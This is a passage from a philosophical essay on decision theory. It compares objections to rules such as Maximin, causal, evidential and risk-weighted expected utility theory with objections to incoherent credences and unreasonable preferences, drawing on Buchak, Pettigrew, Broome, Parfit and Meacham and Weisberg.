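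Two procedures can also agree on every case so far but differ in how they can respond to new information. If an investor enters the same expected return, variance and correlations for all assets into an optimiser, it produces the equal split, so she holds the same portfolio as an investor who follows 1/N. But if one fund announces a large increase in its fees, she can enter the lower return and calculate again, while the other investor's rule gives him no way to respond. The ability to use new information is an advantage of her procedure, but it also exposes her to errors.

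Procedures may differ in usefulness even if they would agree on every possible input. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2010) imagine a black box that perfectly predicts what someone will choose from any set of options. They question how useful it would be, because an economist who wanted to design the best auction for that person wouldn't know why the box gives its answers, and so would have to try every possible auction. Dekel and Lipman are discussing models that predict choices, but the point also applies to procedures for making them. An investor who understands why her program recommends a portfolio can notice when its assumptions fail and improve it. This advantage lies in the later choices she will be able to make, so it doesn't show that a procedure can be better without making any possible act better.

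None of these faults explains what went wrong with the tennis bets. A bettor who follows Maximin only has to compare two amounts of money each time. She does this instantly, without effort or error, and still fails to win the pound.

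## How these criticisms compare with criticisms of beliefs and values

A critic can work out in advance that the Maximin bettor who misses a sure pound could have done better whatever happened. The same is true of a person who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain. For this person, doing better means being more accurate, that is, having higher credences in truths and lower ones in falsehoods.

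To measure inaccuracy, we can count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then add up the squared distances between these numbers and the person's credences.

| | Rain | No rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent credences | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| Coherent credences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

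The coherent credences are more accurate in both states. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, on the squared measure, any credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate in every state than some coherent set, and that coherent credences never have this defect. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) explain in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* that he also showed that the credences without this defect are the ones that avoid a sure loss to a bookmaker.

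Credences can be coherent and still be bad. Suppose someone under dark clouds is 1% confident that it will rain and 99% confident that it won't. These credences are coherent, so a critic has to appeal to the evidence and perhaps later, if it rains, to the fact that it did.

Criticism of beliefs also relies on decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), nearly all arguments of this kind combine a measure of how good it is to have certain beliefs with a norm for choosing between options. The table's argument uses Dominance, which forbids an option that is worse than some alternative in every state. Other arguments need stronger norms, such as maximising expected value. Suppose that for one person a true belief is worth 2, a false belief is worth −3, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If her credence in a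 proposition is p, believing it has an expected value of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.6. For someone who values a true belief at 1 and a false one at −2, the threshold is 2/3. So if both are 65% confident on the same evidence, the first should believe the proposition and the second should suspend judgement. A follower of Maximin would suspend judgement about anything uncertain, because believing it could turn out worse than suspending judgement.

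Even the comparison in the table depends on the measure. If we add up plain distances instead of squared ones, both sets of credences score 1 in both states. De Finetti's result holds for a large class of other measures, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object to all of them. Epistemologists who use these arguments want the value of accuracy to be independent of anyone's preferences. However, the standard way to put numbers on value starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, and requires those preferences to satisfy axioms such as Independence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that nothing justifies the numbers without the preferences. If they are right, the case against incoherent credences depends more on preferences than it appears to.

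### Bribes for believing

One inaccurate belief can make a person's beliefs more accurate overall. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss a case by the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her credence that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If she is certain of what she sees, her best credence that each of the others will come out is 1/2, and her total inaccuracy on the squared measure is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make herself certain that the first child isn't there, all ten would come out, she could be certain of that too, and her total inaccuracy would be only 1.

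Greaves thinks accuracy arguments wrongly imply that Emily should take this bribe. Konek and Levinstein reply that we should assess the act of adopting a belief differently from the belief itself. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man shopping from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's record doesn't match the man's basket, the mistake is in the record. On their view, we similarly judge acts by what they bring about and beliefs by how well they fit the world. Emily would gain accuracy by taking the bribe, but she would then know that certainty about all eleven children would fit the world better than the beliefs she had.

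Like Emily, the hitchhiker who would pay to become someone who pays is responding to a reward. Emily's reward is a reason to acquire a belief and the hitchhiker's is a reason to acquire a disposition, but neither reward makes the belief or the disposition correct. Which belief is correct for Emily depends on whether a child is there, while it is less clear what would determine which decision theory is correct for the hitchhiker.

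### Whether preferences can be unreasonable

Many decision theorists hold a moderate version of Hume's view, on which any single preference is allowed but an agent's preferences must cohere. John Broome argued in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* that this position is unstable. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly.

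Maurice can deny that these preferences form a cycle by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone to Rome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we always allow such distinctions, nobody's preferences ever form a cycle, and the coherence requirement forbids nothing. If we never allow them, we accuse Maurice of irrationality when he may have a good reason. Broome's rule is that outcomes differ only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. To apply it, we have to judge whether it is reasonable to care about cowardice, which is the sort of judgement Humeans hoped to avoid.

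A Humean might distinguish outcomes by Maurice's own attitudes, so that two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes if he really prefers one to the other. But Maurice can never choose between them, because each is available only alongside a different alternative. No choice could reveal the preference, and anyone accused of having cyclic preferences could claim to have a similar one. The Humean can answer that people know by introspection what they care about, but must then give up the idea that preferences are only dispositions to choose.

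Parfit thought that even coherent preferences could be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will mind it when it comes. His preferences today contain no cycle, and we can represent them with a utility function that gives no weight to future Tuesdays. Parfit calls them irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 article, arguing that he seems irrational mainly because we fail to imagine him in detail.

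One could also hold that the man is mistaken but not irrational. Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, examines the philosopher Richard Bradley's proposal that preferences are judgements about which things are more desirable, all things considered. Like beliefs, such judgements can be consistent but mistaken. Bradley holds that rationality requires only that people make consistent judgements and choose well in light of them.

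A decision theory could have a fault like the one Parfit finds in the man's preferences. One example is a rule of following EDT on Tuesdays and CDT on every other day. Someone who follows this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem on Tuesday and two on Wednesday, even if her credences and utilities stay the same. The natural complaint is that the day of the week has nothing to do with what makes a choice rational, which assumes that something does make a choice rational. One could make this complaint whether or not the rule ever costs her money.

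### What could play the part of truth

One candidate is how acts actually turn out. Pettigrew used this idea to argue against Buchak's theory, treating the value a theory gives an act as an estimate of the utility the act will produce. Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin. Eulalie maximises expected utility, and Rhoda again has the risk function r(p) = p².

| | Eulalie's value | Rhoda's value | Utility if heads | Utility if tails |
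|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

However the coin lands, Eulalie's squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's to 75² + 25² = 6,250. Pettigrew proved that, if we count credences among a person's estimates, then for anyone who departs from expected utility theory, some set of estimates that fits the theory is more accurate than theirs in every state.

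This argument resembles the one against incoherent credences, but Buchak gives good reasons to think it is weaker. Rhoda's estimates are worse in both states, but her choice isn't, since not betting is better than losing a bet. She also doesn't care about all errors equally, because she gives more weight to what happens when an act goes badly. Most importantly, Buchak thinks a decision theory should rank acts as means to the agent's ends, not estimate how they will turn out, and the two sides disagree about the right ranking. Rhoda could therefore accept 50 as the best estimate for each bet and still prefer not to bet. Buchak admits the drawback that Rhoda can't regard her theory's values as attempts at accuracy in the ordinary sense.

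A patient can sensibly take a medicine that turns out to be the wrong one, so actual results are also a poor standard for rational choice. Bradley holds that rationality can't require different things of two people in the same state of mind, even if one of them has been misled about the world. On that view, what makes a decision theory true would have to be a fact about which choices fit which states of mind. Anyone who finds such facts mysterious may hope to explain a theory's faults as faults in something more familiar.

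### A theory as a belief about rationality

One might say that holding CDT is just believing its claim about which acts are rational. On this view, the only fault the theory can have is being false. Someone's belief in it could be badly supported, but that would be a fault in her, not in the theory.

If theories are objects of belief, people can be unsure which is true. MacAskill argued in a 2016 article that agents should respond to this uncertainty by hedging between decision theories. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is 99% accurate, has credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT. Taking one box is $979,000 better according to EDT and $1,000 worse according to CDT. If she weighs these differences by her credences, she takes one box when 979,000c is greater than 1,000(1 − c), which means c is above about 0.1%. If the visible box contains $900,000 instead of $1,000,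 the differences become $80,000 and $900,000, and c must be above about 92%. MacAskill thinks this hedging explains why people's intuitions about the problem change with the stakes.

The agent needs a rule for combining the theories. This calculation multiplies each theory's figures by her credence in the theory and adds the results, which is expected utility theory applied at a higher level. It also assumes that a unit of value under one theory equals a unit under the other. If she is unsure about the higher rule too, she needs another rule. At some point she has to follow a rule without first consulting her beliefs about it. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895. Someone who accepts an argument's premises, and that they imply its conclusion, still has to draw the conclusion. So treating a theory as a belief accounts for the claim but not for the disposition, since a person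 can believe CDT and still be disposed to take one box.

### A theory as a list of verdicts

Another proposal treats a theory as its verdicts on all possible decision problems, so any fault in the theory is a fault in an act it permits or requires. This fits the objection that Maximin ranks a certain pound above a near-certain fortune. It fits the tennis bets less well, because a cautious person could reasonably decline either bet alone. We could include verdicts on plans and sequences and object to one of those. But critics of Rhoda's instructions to her stockbroker object to a combination of verdicts, each of which they might accept separately.

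Bradley would trace such conflicts to the judgements behind the acts. Thoma explains that Bradley thinks consistency requirements apply to mental states and judgements, not to choices. On his view, preferences between gambles are already all-things-considered judgements, so the only rule left for choice is to take what you prefer. The dispute between Eulalie and Rhoda is then about which sets of judgements are consistent. Thoma argues that attitudes besides these judgements can also constrain rational choice, so a theory of choice would have to cover more than that one rule.

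A list of verdicts also omits the reasons for them. A follower of EDT who has noticed her urge to smoke may smoke, as CDT recommends. A causal theorist will think she does the right thing for the wrong reason, since she smokes only because smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Wrong reasons usually lead to a wrong act in some other case, and causal theorists can cite XOR Blackmail, where they think a householder who follows EDT acts wrongly even after noticing her inclinations. But they could criticise the smoker's reason before anyone had thought of that case.

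### Moving the oddity into utilities or credences

The most ambitious way to reduce criticisms of decision theories to criticisms of beliefs and values is to keep expected utility theory as the only rule and explain any odd behaviour by odd utilities or credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that many people would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that these shoppers enjoy a large percentage discount for its own sake, and so maximise expected utility. But if we count every impulse, bias and habit as part of utility, nobody can fail to maximise it, so the theory gives no advice.

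Pettigrew redescribes Rhoda in a more disciplined way. He treats the same outcome as different when it results from different acts, and gives each version a new utility so that an act's expected utility equals its old risk-weighted value. Buchak tests this on an act with three outcomes, which have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 for Rhoda and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. On Buchak's theory, the act's value is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

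1. The worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, the middle one 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33 and the best 0.4² = 0.16.
2. Dividing each weight by the outcome's probability gives 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4.
3. Multiplying the old utilities by these numbers gives the new ones.

The table also shows what happens if we first subtract 3 from all the old utilities, which should make no difference because their zero point is arbitrary.

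| | Worst | Middle | Best | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old utilities | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.14 |
| New utilities | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.14 |
| Old utilities minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.14 |
| New utilities after subtracting 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.14 |

Buchak grants that Pettigrew has solved a difficulty with earlier redescriptions, which could give an outcome two different utilities when it tied with another. But the new numbers don't measure anything recognisable. In the second row, the worst outcome counts as better than the best one, although Rhoda would rather have the best one for certain. In the fourth row the order reverses, yet her preferences between acts haven't changed. Buchak concludes that the new utility mixes two attitudes that are easy to understand separately: how much Rhoda values an outcome and how much weight she gives to the worse possibilities.

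A constructivist who treats utilities as only a way of representing preferences may find this less troubling. But even a successful redescription wouldn't answer the complaint about sure loss, because the tennis bettor would still lose a pound. Her critics would ask why she values the same sum differently depending on the act it comes from. That is a version of Broome's question about Maurice, and answering it requires judging which preferences are reasonable.

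Treating Rhoda's caution as part of her credences works no better. A bet that pays 100 on heads is worth 25 to her, as it would be to an expected utility maximiser who was 25% confident of heads. But the same bet on tails is also worth 25 to her, so she would need a credence of 0.25 in each. These credences are incoherent, and their inaccuracy is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 however the coin lands, compared with 0.5 for a credence of a half in each. This replaces a criticism of her rule with a criticism of beliefs she doesn't hold, since she thinks the coin is fair.

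### What representation theorems leave open

Defenders of this reduction often appeal to representation theorems. A typical theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, exactly one utility function. Her preferences may then seem to fix what she believes and values.

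Meacham and Weisberg deny this. In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, without changing his preferences. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it depends only on his preferences. So we can represent him as an expected utility maximiser although he has stopped being one.

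A constructivist will say that the story is impossible, because credences and utilities are only summaries of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a substantial and implausible claim about the mind. Beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to choice. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still leave the room to avoid one. If we define credences and utilities by the theorem, everyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so there is no point in asking whether people ought to.

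The theorem also singles out one set of beliefs only among those that obey the laws of probability. We could describe Eulalie's degree of belief in each proposition as the square of the usual number, so that she believes heads and tails to degree 1/4 each, and add that she takes square roots before weighing outcomes. All her choices would stay the same. The philosopher Lyle Zynda concludes from such possibilities that only the order of someone's beliefs is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we would then lose the difference between being slightly and much more confident. That difference helps to explain, for example, why some choices between bets take longer than others. If they are right, there is a fact about whether a squaring belongs to an agent's beliefs or to her decision rule, even when her choices don't reveal it.

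### When the line is a matter of description

Within a limited range of choices, a cautious rule and cautious values may lead to the same decisions. Suppose Rhoda's utility is proportional to money, but she values a gamble that pays £X with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at p²X pounds. Stella maximises expected utility, but her utility is the square root of the amount she wins. For her, the same gamble has an expected utility of p√X, which is also the utility of p²X pounds for certain. They therefore put the same price on every gamble with a single prize.

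Rhoda and Stella value a gamble differently when it has two prizes. If a fair coin pays £100 on heads and £36 on tails, Rhoda values the gamble at 36 + 0.25 × 64 = £52. Stella's expected utility is (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so she values it at £64. Whether their caution lies in the rule or in the values is therefore a matter of description only if we limit ourselves to gambles with one prize.

How we describe outcomes can also change what a rule recommends. Rhoda's theory allows the Allais preferences if we treat sums of money as final outcomes. But people want money for what it does to their lives, and those effects are uncertain too. Suppose, to simplify, that a life can only be good or bad, and that each prize gives Rhoda some probability of a good one. With a utility of 1 for a good life and 0 for a bad one, an act's risk-weighted value is r(P), where P is its total probability of leading to a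 good life. Since r rises with P, she prefers the act with the higher P. Her preferences then satisfy Independence, and the Allais pattern disappears, though her risk function hasn't changed. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) find that Buchak's model is risk-seeking on one natural way of describing the Allais gambles in terms of such larger outcomes.

Some disputes could count as criticism of either an attitude or a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Take an agent whose credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A defender of expected utility theory can say that she should have an exact credence, while a defender of E-Admissibility can say that the theory should allow ranges.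 Her evidence may help to settle the dispute, because if it supports only a range, her credence is reasonable and the theory is too narrow. Evidence about the world doesn't help in this way to settle the dispute about aversion to risk.

### One correct theory, or a choice like a choice of values

Realists hold that one decision theory is correct whether or not anyone accepts it. In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit defended the general view that some truths about reasons don't depend on what people want. Ralph Wedgwood has defended realism about normative facts and proposed his own decision theory for Newcomb's problem. A realist can say that the Tuesday rule is false, and that at most one of CDT and EDT is true.

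The main difficulty for realists is discovering the correct theory. Meacham and Weisberg suggest that we defend claims about rational choice as we defend claims in ethics, by weighing points for and against them and checking them against our considered judgements about cases. This method is sensible, but it can end in stalemates like the one over the Allais preferences.

Anti-realists deny that there are independent facts to discover. Allan Gibbard, one of the founders of CDT, argued in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* that to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. On this view, a one-boxer and a two-boxer disagree much as people with opposed plans do. Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own evaluative attitudes. If we extend that to decision theories, choosing one resembles choosing what to value. Critics can show someone that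 her commitments conflict or that her theory will cost her money. If she sees all this and keeps the theory, she has missed no further fact. Gibbard can still call her irrational, but he would be expressing his own norms.

Buchak combines elements of both views. On her view, people are rational if and only if they maximise risk-weighted expected utility. This sets one standard for everyone, but it lets people have different risk functions, just as they have different utilities, and it includes expected utility maximisers as a special case. By this standard, Eulalie and Rhoda follow the same theory but have different attitudes to risk.

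Anti-realism makes it easier to understand why informed people go on disagreeing about Newcomb's problem. Its weakness is that people need a standard for choosing a decision theory, and a follower of Maximin who uses Maximin as that standard has no reason to give it up. A realist can say she is wrong even if she never discovers this by her own standards, but must explain how anyone could know.

### The seven charges side by side

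The table sorts the criticisms by what the critic holds fixed and whose standard the critic applies. A criticism is internal if it uses only the criticised theory's own standards.

| Case and target | What is held fixed | Whose standard | Internal? | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis bets (Maximin, REU) | Credences, utilities and both offers | The bettor's own preference for more money in every state | Yes | If she knows about both offers she can plan, and otherwise she never knowingly refuses the pound |
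| Newcomb's problem (CDT) | Utilities and the predictor's method, but not the contents of the box | The critic's comparison of average earnings | No | Two-boxers take all the money available to them |
| Psychopath Button (CDT) | Utilities and the evidence each act provides, but not credences about one's own act | The critic's demand for advice that survives being taken | Only if the theory is meant as advice | A verdict may change when the agent gets new evidence |
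| Adversarial Offer (CDT) | Utilities and the seller's accuracy | The buyer's own wish not to lose money he could keep | Yes for the Monday fee, disputed for the purchase alone | A version of CDT that requires stable choices never approves the purchase |
| Parfit's hitchhiker (CDT, EDT) | Utilities and the driver's skill | The theory's own assessment of dispositions | Yes for the disposition, no for the act | A rational disposition can lead to irrational acts |
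| Stockbroker's instructions (REU) | Credences, utilities and the chance of each problem | The theory's own ranking of strategies | Yes | Instructions and investments are different gambles |
| Equal-split portfolio (optimising from estimates) | The investor's aims and the market data | The investor's own measures of risk and return | Yes, but only against the procedure | Better forecasts would improve the results |

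The internal charges about the tennis bets and the stockbroker's instructions most resemble the charge that someone's credences are incoherent. In both cases, the critic shows a person a conflict between things she already accepts, and realists and anti-realists can both accept this kind of criticism. But incoherent credences conflict at a single time, while the bettor and Rhoda can say that they faced different options on different occasions.

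The complaint about earnings is closer to Parfit's complaint about future Tuesdays. A two-boxer can know all the figures and have consistent preferences, so the critic has to argue that she is relying on the wrong comparison. But she has a better answer than Parfit's man, because it is at least plausible that a rational choice depends on causal influence.

Criticising the portfolio calculation is more like criticising how someone forms her beliefs. A person who reads only one newspaper may end up with true beliefs on a day when the paper is right, but her method is still faulty. The investor's method is likewise faulty, even in a decade when the investor is lucky.
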